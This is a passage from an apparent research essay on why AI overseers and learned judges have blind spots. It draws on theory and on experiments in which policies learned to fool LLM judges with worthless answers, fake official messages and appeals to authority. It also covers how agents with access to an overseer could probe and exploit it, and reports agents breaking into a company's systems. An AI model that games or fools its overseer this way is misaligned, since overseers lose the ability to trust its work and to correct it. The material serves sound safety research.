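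If Turner is right, fragility determines how much harm a false approval does, but it doesn't explain why agents can find one. Adding a forgotten value to U would remove some false approvals or make them less harmful, but agents could still exploit U's other errors. Turner proposes building agents that hold the values themselves instead of aiming for a grader's approval.

### When an objective leaves something out

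Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study mathematically how much harm an omission can do. They describe the world by attributes that people want more of, and give a robot an objective that counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as possible.

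The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Each further increase in an attribute therefore uses up more of that limit. Raising one from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

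Revenue is easy to measure, well-being is extremely hard to measure, and engagement and diversity are in between. Suppose the designers count only revenue and engagement. The starting point and route in this table are invented, but they stay within the budget.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
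| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue. In the last step it gives up all remaining diversity and well-being, two points of true value, to gain 0.14 points on the objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of the example, true value ended up below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective counted.

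This loss is limited because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. A stronger theorem gives conditions under which true value falls below any chosen level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause this. In addition, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible to achieve or worse than any chosen level. Formally, for every level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a value of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Diminishing returns and rising costs can produce this condition.

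Neth's earlier example shows how much the outcome depends on the lower limit. True value was x + y, but the objective counted only x. Optimization ended with a true value of about 4.25 because y could not fall below 0. If y can fall to −10, x rises by only another 0.07, but true value drops to about −5.7. If y can fall to −100, true value drops to about −95.7, with almost no further gain in x.

Neth objects that the theorem's condition excludes every measure of value with a lowest possible level, although there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. Optimizing an incomplete objective can do harm under such a measure too, so the condition doesn't identify what makes omissions harmful. Some omissions are also harmless. Suppose true value is x + 2y, neither good can be negative, and the two can add up to at most 5. Maximizing y alone gives y = 5 and x = 0, for a true value of 10. This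 is the highest possible, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x.

Hospitals have limited resources, since staff and beds used for one purpose can't be used for another at the same time. But the harm a hospital can do is limited by the number of people it serves, so the prediction of arbitrarily low value doesn't literally apply to it.

### When the objective omits nothing

Including everything people care about in an objective wouldn't remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) considers objectives that increase with every attribute people value but trade those attributes off at the wrong rates. In its example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients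 and serve as many meals as possible, leaving customers with no satisfaction at all.

An outcome is efficient if improving one attribute would require worsening another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, every efficient outcome, however poor by human standards, is optimal under some objective that rewards all the right attributes. The agent ends up at an efficient outcome, so it at least wastes nothing.

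An agent can cause a disaster even if it disagrees with people about very few outcomes. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, diverting one of them at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three settings but values the crash at 1.0 will choose the crash. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and an agent could agree with people on over 99.9999% of them and still choose a crash.

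In a continuous version of the model, an objective can meet any limit on its average rate of disagreement with human values, however strict, and still rank the worst possible state highest. The proof constructs such an objective by starting from human values and adding a very narrow spike at that state.

These results depend on what "slightly wrong" means. If U were within a small ε of V on every plan, choosing the plan with the highest U would lose at most 2ε of true value, because U could overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best plan by ε. An objective with a narrow spike is exactly right on almost every plan but as wrong as possible on a few. Testing an overseer on a sample of ordinary plans can't reliably show whether its errors are small everywhere or very large on a few plans.

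A small misplaced reward can have a large effect too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers objectives that give some reward for things people want only as a means to something else. In its main example, achieving the real goal brings a large reward but commits the agent to a very long time in a less rewarding state. If the reward for the means is even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent earns more on average by holding on to the means and never pursuing the goal. Similarly, a hospital overseer that gave a little credit for empty beds, which are useful because new patients can fill them, might reward an agent for keeping them empty.

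This shows that ruinous objectives exist, but not that training produces them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that the most natural objectives to pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each objective. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

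The models also assume that optimization reaches the error. In Cross and colleagues' model, every possible state starts with some chance of occurring, and the agent's power to concentrate on the states it prefers grows without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise assume that the robot eventually maximizes its objective. These theorems concern the damage a faulty objective can do once a search has succeeded, so they are not evidence that a search of realistic length will succeed.

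### Whether learned values would be close enough

The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that small errors in learned values may not be catastrophic. She compares values to human faces. A face drawn from a description that left out the nose would look grotesque, but image generators that learned from photographs produce convincing faces without a written description.

This is a good reply to the worry that developers will forget a whole dimension of value, because a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing has presumably encountered the fact that people dislike repetition. The comparison is weaker for an overseer. An image generator produces typical faces, but an overseer is more like a program that scores how face-like a picture is, and searching for the highest-scoring picture could turn up one that looks nothing like a face. Grace's argument is therefore more reassuring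 when agents imitate good plans than when they compete for the top score.

Values may also be less fragile if they include respect for other people's autonomy. An agent that wanted people to run their own lives would not need a complete account of what they value, because people could supply the missing parts themselves. For example, it might let them stop repeating an experience even if it knew nothing about boredom. Carlsmith similarly suggests that some intrinsic concern for how things go by other people's standards could fairly easily make the fragility claim false, particularly for agents whose other wants are easy to satisfy.

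The overseer would still have to learn what autonomy is. An agent could present the deadline plan as respecting patient choice, since every patient receives a letter and is free to answer it. An overseer that treats silence as a decision to leave the waiting list would approve the plan. Respect for autonomy can reduce the harm from many omissions at once, but the overseer then depends heavily on learning this one concept correctly. It is also unclear whether respect for autonomy would survive small errors in learning.

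### Why errors should make things worse

Stuart Armstrong's *The reverse Goodhart problem* questions why an imperfect measure should lead to harm at all. Suppose that pushing U higher eventually drives V down. Armstrong defines another possible goal:

V′ = 2U − V

It follows that V′ − U = U − V, so V′ exceeds U by as much as V falls short of it. A plan with a U of 12 and a V of −10 has a V′ of 34. Someone whose true goal was V′ would get even more from optimizing U than the U score indicated. V and V′ are symmetric in the algebra, so Armstrong concludes that people who expect disaster must be relying on something specific about human values.

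His more natural example is a person who wants to raise total or average welfare but measures only the welfare of the worst-off. If they do well by this cautious measure, they may do even better by the true one.

A commenter on Armstrong's post replies that V′ contains U by construction, which is a reason to expect them to rise together, but that no such reason connects gross domestic product (GDP) with human flourishing. GDP and flourishing may go together in familiar economies, but if someone pushes production far beyond familiar levels, flourishing should by default drift back towards its average. Another commenter points out that people usually have to give something up to get more of what they measure, as in the model with limited resources.

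The optimizer's curse predicts only that the winning plan's score will be too high on average, and an overrated plan can still be good. Fragility would explain why the plan's true value often falls far short of its score. If a good outcome depends on many things being right at once, a big change made for some other reason will probably spoil at least one of them. For example, if a plan must leave twenty essential conditions intact, and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving, all twenty will survive only about 12% of the time.

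Armstrong also sees fragility as a plausible explanation, but warns that it depends on how one describes the world. Both fragility and Goodhart effects become much weaker if the underlying variables are already something like the minimum of several others, since raising a minimum requires raising whatever is lowest. An overseer could apply this idea by scoring each plan on its weakest aspect, but this helps only if it checks every aspect that matters. The process reward model that gave full marks to an empty solution did so even though it scored each solution by its worst step.

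### When people's own judgments can be manipulated

So far V has been fixed, and the overseer has tried to match it. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, doubts that human judgments provide a fixed standard. He suspects that people's values make sense only in a small region of possible situations, and that outside it their judgments are more or less random. If so, people have blind spots too, which other people or AI systems could exploit deliberately. Even a well-meaning AI could lead people into them by accident.

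An overseer that copied human judgments perfectly would inherit the weakness. Suppose the hospital's agent wants to close a ward and writes a moving account of one child who would benefit. The account is true but very unusual, and the managers would approve the closure after reading it. An overseer that predicts their verdict correctly will approve it too. Better training data can bring U closer to what the managers would say, but that doesn't help here because the managers' own judgment is at fault.

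In an exchange with Dai, another writer asked by what standard such a judgment could be wrong, since if someone's values rank one strange situation above another, the ranking is correct by those values. The writer also expected people to be indifferent between truly alien situations, and thought that many apparent mistakes about values are really mistakes about facts. Dai had no complete answer, but replied that people seem to apply their values to a mental picture of a situation, which breaks down if the situation is strange enough. He also argued that some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. For example, a value that someone can defend after careful thought seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He suggested that ineffective charities may already exploit the part of the mind that judges how much good a donation does.

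The other writer also thought that an AI with a person's values would share that person's objection to manipulation and try hard to avoid it. Dai worried that good intentions wouldn't be enough. An AI may face choices that it can't settle without human guidance, and the way it asks could change the answer. It may be too cautious to act, or not cautious enough and distort people's values while trying not to.

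The objection that no judgment can be wrong by its own standard is weakest when people later reject their own judgment. If the hospital's managers would withdraw their approval on learning how unusual the child's case was, that is good evidence the approval was wrong. V could then mean what people would still endorse once they knew how an agent had gained their approval. But that endorsement is also a human judgment, and an agent that can influence the managers' first judgment may be able to influence their second.

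## How supervised agents come upon a blind spot

A blind spot does no harm until an agent produces something that falls inside it. An agent can reach one through training, through an explicit search over plans, or by reasoning about its overseer, and it intends to exploit the blind spot only in the last case.

An agent could arrive at the hospital plan that removes patients who miss a five-day deadline in three ways. Training can reinforce the plan after the policy writes it by chance, or an explicit search can pick it out of many candidates. An agent that reasons about its overseer might also work out that the overseer rewards short lists without checking why names disappear, and write the plan for that reason. The text of the plan could be identical in all three cases. A developer who reads the agent's reasoning might catch the deliberate exploit, but would find no intent to exploit the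 overseer in the other two cases.

### Reinforcement learning against a judge

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model being trained, called the policy, receives a task and writes several answers to it, say eight. A judge gives each answer a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, then moves on to new tasks.

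If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

When the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer has an advantage of 2.47, and each of the others has −0.35. When it accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.54. When it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

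The training update does not depend on why the judge accepted an answer. Suppose seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail, and the judge accepts an eighth answer that contains no work. That answer gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a correct solution would have got in its place.

Repeating the same procedure many times can produce strategies nobody had in mind. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, describes a process that tries new strategies, keeps whatever works and adds up millions of small discoveries. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, and later dropped some of them for patterns of its own. The rules of Go determine who wins, so these discoveries made the program better at Go. When a learned judge supplies the score, some of the discoveries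 may be ways to get a high score without doing the task.

### Training as the attacker

An agent may exploit a flaw in its overseer without planning to. Suppose the hospital's agent has a habit of thinking through the history of each ward before drafting a rota, and this happens to trigger a flaw that raises the score the overseer gives. The agent never thinks about the overseer. It has the habit because earlier versions of the policy that had it scored better, so in that sense the exploit comes from the training process. This is a problem for the hope that an overseer that is smarter than the agent, and can see some of its thinking, will notice any plan to fool it. Anyone who inspects this agent's thoughts will find only some local history.

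People can do this too. Someone who relies on an imperfect attack detector to defend a computer network might try various measures, one of which happens to stop the detector from registering intruders. Reported attacks fall, so they adopt the measure everywhere, sincerely believing that it works.

One reply to this worry is that training usually changes a model gradually, so an exploit should take many updates to develop. If it takes at least r updates, the overseer could inspect the model more often than every r updates, and developers could retrain from the last sound version. The overseer can also withhold approval even if it is only unsure about an agent. And if the overseer knows everything the agent knows, there is no gap in knowledge for the agent to exploit.

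These replies are only partly convincing. A simple training process can still make far more attempts than the agent could alone, and future training methods may change models in larger jumps. Equal knowledge rules out exploits that rely on a secret, but the habit of recalling ward history doesn't rely on one. Withholding approval when unsure doesn't help if the overseer confidently approves behaviour in a blind spot. Regular inspection works only if the overseer recognises a developing exploit, so it fails if the policy can reach a blind spot through a series of changes that each look acceptable.

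Training might remove an agent's bad intentions while making exploitation worse. The agent in the earlier example looks for high-scoring plans that also benefit a favoured supplier. A similar agent that cared slightly more about approval and slightly less about the supplier would score higher, so further training should favour it. This process could eventually remove the interest in the supplier, although reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that. The resulting agent would have no hidden aim, but training would have fitted it more closely to the overseer's score, including its errors.

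### Predicting which flaw comes first

A judge can have many flaws, and testing the judge alone doesn't reveal which of them a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict it before training. Their measure, called exposure, is:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers the policy writes in each training step. The propensity p is the share of those answers that use a given flaw, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the judge wrongly accepts them. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the flaw when training begins. A flaw that the judge always accepts has no exposure if the policy never writes answers that trigger it.

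To test the idea, the researchers trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model on math problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked the answers without affecting training. The study covered 14 kinds of worthless answer that earlier research had found could fool such judges, including punctuation alone, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness, and text made to look like an official message to the judge.

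The seven judges ranged from 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters. The researchers measured the accuracy of six of them on the policy's ordinary answers, and those six were right 93% to 99% of the time, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally. To find the false-positive rates, the researchers gave each judge an example of every kind of worthless answer on 471 problems.

Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds, too few for training to reinforce within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the rates by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with worthless ones. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the rates, so that each kind made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Because a kind's rate didn't depend on how readily a judge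 accepted it, the researchers could separate the effect of propensity from that of false-positive rate.

There were 36 main training runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, two levels of difficulty and three versions of the policy. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and the last three had no seeded flaws. Each run lasted 300 steps, and each step used 32 problems with eight answers per problem. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

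The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs. In all 12, the flaw it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither of these two factors.

Exposure is only slightly better than the false-positive rate alone at predicting whether a flaw will be exploited at all. In the 24 core runs, a randomly chosen exploited flaw had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. The false-positive rate probably does so well because judges almost always reject many of the 14 kinds of flaw, which rules those kinds out whatever the policy writes. Exposure is most useful for predicting which of the remaining flaws a policy will exploit first.

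A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge specifically to check answers raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the fine-tuned judge accepted two kinds of empty answer on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

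### An example with two flaws

The researchers also ran a cleaner test with only two flaws at a time, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different winner than one of its two factors did alone. In one run, the first flaw was appealing to authority instead of doing the mathematics, and the second was claiming to be correct and promising a proof without giving one. The policy wrote 256 answers at each step.

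| Flaw | Share of the policy's answers | Answers per step | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 2.16% | 5.5 | 61% | 3.4 |
| Promised proof | 0.39% | 1.0 | 90% | 0.9 |

At the start of training, the expected number of rewards from the appeal to authority was almost four times that from the promised proof, even though the promised proof would look most worrying in tests of the judge alone. The researchers recorded a prediction that the policy would exploit the appeal to authority first, at around step 81 and probably between steps 43 and 151. Exploitation began at step 50.

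Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all six runs of this kind. Exploitation always began within the predicted range, but earlier than the central prediction, because rewards accumulated faster than in the main runs. The predictions were based on the main runs, where the number of steps before exploitation was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. We would expect this pattern if exploitation begins after a flaw has been rewarded a fairly fixed number of times. In the main runs, exploited flaws had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

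### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, the policy did not learn to exploit even flaws with exposures as high as 9.4. Each run on easy problems was paired with a run on hard problems that used the same judge and starting policy. In seven of these 12 pairs, exploitation occurred only on the hard problems.

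Early in training, the judges accepted the same share of worthless answers, 14.7%, on easy and hard problems, but each successful exploit pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems. The difference came from the other answers in each group. On hard problems most honest attempts fail, and the vulnerable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all answers, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

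Training also discourages an exploit when the judge rejects it, because its advantage is negative. On average, training reinforces an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts an appeal to authority 61% of the time and ordinary answers 64% of the time, training favors honest work. On a hard problem where the judge accepts only 21% of ordinary answers, the same exploit is almost three times as likely as an ordinary answer to be rewarded.

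The easy and hard problems in this experiment also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. People want AI overseers mainly for work they can't check themselves, and some of that work will be so hard that agents often fail at it. If difficulty explains most of the contrast, agents would have the most to gain from exploits on that hard work. The result also fits the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, in which a small policy that could solve hardly any competition problems learned to earn high scores with wrong answers.

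### Takeovers and blocked flaws

In the example with two flaws, the policy began to exploit the promised proof 20 steps after it began to exploit the appeal to authority. By step 300, the promised proof had replaced the appeal to authority. Exposure didn't predict this because it describes only the policy at the start of training.

The reason is that each answer competes with its group. A flaw's average advantage is proportional to:

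(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

At first the judge accepted about 22% of all answers. With q = 0.22, the formula gives 0.94 for the appeal to authority and 1.64 for the promised proof. The promised proof gained more each time it appeared, but the appeal to authority spread first because it appeared more than five times as often. Once the appeal to authority filled most groups, q approached 0.61, the rate at which the judge accepted that appeal. At q = 0.61, the formula gives 0 for the appeal to authority and 0.59 for the promised proof, so only the promised proof could still spread.

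A second flaw can take over in this way only if the policy keeps producing it. In another run with the same judge and seeding rates, the promised proof disappeared from the policy's answers early on, and the appeal to authority remained. In all six runs where a second flaw took hold later, the judge accepted it more readily than the first. Continued training can thus move the policy from a flaw that is easy to find to one that the judge accepts more reliably.

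Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with one flaw blocked by a rule. In two runs, blocking the flaw with the highest false-positive rate made no difference because the policy had been exploiting a different one. In a third, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and the policy turned to the flaw with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. The fourth prediction failed. The next flaw by exposure was text posing as an official message, but the judge accepted it on only 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the starting policy's answers. Using this text therefore gained the policy little, and it first exploited the flaw ranked third by exposure instead.

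In the two runs where the researchers blocked the flaw the policy had originally exploited, the policy began to exploit another flaw only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Repairing known flaws one at a time may therefore delay exploitation very little if the judge has others with similar exposure.

### How far these results reach

The evidence comes from one small policy and one type of mathematics problem. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. In the main runs, worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than developers would include by accident. The experiments with two flaws used a more realistic share but covered only three pairs of flaws and two judges. In the 24 core runs, exploitation became more common as the seeding rate rose, from none of 112 cases at 0.3% to two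 at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, but this trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The judges also had an easier job than a hospital overseer, because they only had to compare an answer with the correct one. The worthless answers were also easy for a person to recognize. Even without an answer key, developers could spot a policy that writes only punctuation, but they would find it much harder to spot one that gradually shortens reply deadlines.

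Exposure is also hard to measure for the flaws that matter most. Developers can estimate how often a policy triggers a known flaw, but they can't measure the false-positive rate of one that nobody has thought of. A larger policy may find kinds of exploit that developers haven't listed.

A policy is less likely to learn to exploit a blind spot that it rarely encounters in training. Suppose one hospital plan in 10,000 falls into the blind spot, and a policy writes 256 plans per step. Even if the overseer approved every such plan, the exposure would be about 0.026 rewarded plans per step, or about eight in 300 steps. In the mathematics experiments, policies were rewarded hundreds of times for exploiting a flaw before the exploit became common. If the same pattern held for a flaw this rare, which nobody has tested, the exploit would take more than 10,000 steps to become common. Longer training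 would make it more likely that a policy reaches that point, and writing more plans per step would reduce the number of steps needed.

A real overseer might give less protection, because it could award graded scores. In the experiments, the judge either accepted or rejected an answer, so the policy had to produce a complete exploit to earn anything. A hospital overseer might score a 60-day reply deadline slightly above no deadline, and a 30-day deadline slightly above that. Training could then move towards the five-day deadline in small steps that each raise the score, without the policy having to write the extreme plan by chance.

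### Explicit search needs only one success

An explicit search doesn't have to change the agent, so it doesn't need a long series of rewards. In the example with 10,000 candidate plans, a single plan in the blind spot was enough, and there was a 63% chance that the candidates included one. The search can also alter the best plans, score them again and keep the changes that raise their scores. It then reaches plans that the agent would almost never write unaided.

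The post *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* gives a small demonstration. When language models judged mathematical reasoning, selecting too strongly for their approval could lower the share that was correct. In another experiment, the reward model imitated a weaker model's judgment but slightly favoured worse reasoning. Selection could then lower the share of correct reasoning without lowering the weaker model's ratings. The bias was in the scoring, so the model that wrote the answers didn't have to be trying to fool the judge. The post cautions that choosing the best of many answers doesn't capture how training behaves, and that a reward model deliberately biased in this way is not a realistic danger.

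### What the agent knows about its overseer

An agent's chance of finding a blind spot also depends on what it can learn about the overseer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the agent has only a general idea of how the overseer might evaluate it. With grey-box access, it can also submit inputs and see the results. With white-box access, it has the overseer's parameters and source code.

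Even general knowledge can replace much trial and error. If an agent has read that the overseer judges waiting lists by their length, its first plan can be to remove patients from the list, whereas it might otherwise have written 10,000 plans before one happened to do so. Such knowledge raises the agent's propensity to exploit the flaw without any training, so a propensity measured before the agent learned of the flaw would be far too low.

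Grey-box access lets the agent experiment. Suppose each reworded version of a harmful request has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of approval. An agent with three attempts has about a 0.3% chance of getting one approved, while an agent with 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance. An agent that learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts.

An agent with white-box access to the overseer can calculate which small changes to a proposal would raise its score fastest. It can also test exploits on its own copy of the overseer. The real overseer would then receive only the finished exploit, and its log would contain no earlier failures to raise suspicion.

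Keeping the overseer's code secret doesn't prevent trial and error during training. A policy that writes 256 answers in each of 300 steps receives 76,800 verdicts. It can't look them up later, but they have shaped its parameters. Training can therefore expose flaws much as grey-box access does, even if the agent has never heard of the overseer. The essay also warns against relying on secrecy more generally, since human researchers have often fooled machine learning systems without first experimenting on them.

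Exploitation is harder if the overseer makes only one final check and has no part in training. The agent may know little about the tests and can't practise on them. It could still try to pass dishonestly if it has aims that extend beyond the test and understands that it is being tested, so here deliberate reasoning matters more than reinforcement.

### Agents that reason about the scorer

Training can also lead a model to reason about its judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that a model rewarded for small shortcuts may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this approach can carry over to new tasks. A policy that has learned to infer what any judge rewards can look for new tricks wherever it works, instead of relying on one trick learned for one judge, such as padding its answers. Researchers disagree about how often current models do this in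 ordinary training.

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, treats the incident as reward hacking, which it calls the first potentially serious danger of its kind that anyone has seen.

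Even if the incident was reward hacking, the agents may not have reasoned about a scorer, because training can also reinforce exploits that no agent intends. Breaking into another company's systems is also a security failure that access controls should prevent. But an agent that set out to learn how a scorer works could also investigate an overseer, and could do so by permitted means, such as reading the overseer's published guidelines or comparing its past verdicts.

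### Many agents with one overseer

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use copies of the same overseer, and each considers 50 proposals a year. If one proposal in 10,000 falls into the blind spot, a single hospital has about a 0.5% chance of receiving one in a given year. Across all the hospitals, the expected number is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

If the agents work separately, only the agents involved in those five cases can learn from them, but if they pool what they learn, all 1,000 can reuse the method behind one false approval. Agents could do this by exchanging messages. They could also do it without communicating directly, since they may all consult the same library of approved proposals, or developers may train every copy on the combined record of rewards. A shared library can spread an exploit without any agent recognising it as one, because a plan that removed patients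 would look like an unusually successful way to shorten a waiting list.

Pooling can also help the people in charge. A harmful plan that spreads to 1,000 hospitals leaves more evidence than one confined to a single hospital, and correcting the shared overseer protects every hospital that uses it. But people would have to find the evidence in what happened to patients, because the overseer's records would contain only routine approvals.

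## Whether a more capable overseer is harder to fool

An overseer that understands hospitals far better than its agents do should see how a five-day reply deadline would affect old and very ill patients. People who hope to make oversight safe by keeping the overseer more capable than its agents rely on this idea. It has some support, since larger and more accurate judges have been harder to fool in several experiments. But a small language model has fooled judges much more capable than itself, and a Go program that plays far better than any human has lost most of its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat.

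### Two accounts of what protects an overseer

On the gap account, an overseer's safety depends on how much more capable it is than its agents, so the same overseer becomes easier to fool as its agents catch up. On the judge account, safety depends on how accurate the overseer's judgments are. A weak agent could then exploit a flawed overseer about as well as a strong agent could, because it only has to find an error by chance, and training then reinforces the behavior that exploits it.

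If the gap account is right, a mediocre overseer is good enough as long as its agents are less capable, and using each generation of models to judge the next is risky. If the judge account is right, being more capable than the agents offers little protection by itself, but a very accurate overseer might remain safe even if its agents are more capable.

Experiments that change only the judge can't show whether exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy or on its capability relative to the policy. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy learned to exploit its judge faster when they made the judge weaker. Both explanations predict this result, because a weaker judge makes more mistakes and is also further behind the policy. Telling them apart requires pairing judges with different policies, so that the less accurate judge has the larger lead over its policy.

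### Two policies and eight judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. Eight judges with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the final answer was right. Four judges were paired with both policies and four with only one, which gave 12 combinations across 42 training runs.

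Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. Wang then compared the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) across all wrong answers during training with its value before training (FPR₀) to calculate a "fooled fraction":

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

This is 0 if training has made no difference and 1 if the judge has come to accept every wrong answer. As a measure of each judge's accuracy, Wang used its AUC before training, which is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge would have an AUC of 1. These are the results for the seven judges that worked with the smaller policy:

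| Judge (parameters) | AUC | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama (8 billion) | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
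| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, although the evidence for OLMo-2 is borderline. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models were more robust. Across all 12 combinations, more accurate judges tended to have lower fooled fractions (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

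The correlation between the fooled fraction and the capability gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Wang measured the gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, after converting both to log-odds. By this measure, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge led the smaller policy by 2.40, while the 7-billion-parameter judge led the larger policy by 1.49. If a larger gap made a judge harder to fool, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. In a second comparison that Wang had also chosen in advance, the judge with the bigger lead again reached one half sooner, after about 19 steps compared with 37.

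These comparisons count against the gap account but don't refute it. They rest on two to four runs per combination, and when Wang compared the two correlations directly, the result couldn't rule out that they were equal. Neither correlation with how quickly a judge was fooled clearly differed from zero.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because a judge's accuracy depends partly on whose work it judges. All four judges that worked with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, probably because a better agent's wrong answers look more like right ones. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, AUC was 0.84 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.81 on the larger policy's. An overseer could therefore become less accurate without changing, because its agents had improved. In these experiments, though, the larger policy did not fool the judges more. Its fooled fraction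 was lower with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and about the same with the other three.

Only one judge was smaller than its policy, which is the case that most worries supporters of the gap account. This judge had 0.6 billion parameters and solved 58.5% of the test problems itself, compared with 61% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy it judged. The policy fooled it no sooner than it fooled a judge the same size as the policy. But the result is weak evidence about overseers that are clearly less capable than their agents, because the smaller judge solved problems nearly as well as the policy. The policy also fooled both judges almost completely, which left little room for a difference between them.

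### What the policies learned instead of mathematics

Training against a judge never raised a policy's average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. With the two weakest judges, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with one and 2% with the other. To test whether the judges were responsible for the lack of improvement, Wang repeated the training, rewarding correct answers instead. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so it was capable of an improvement that the judges' rewards had not produced. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so it might not have improved much under any reward.

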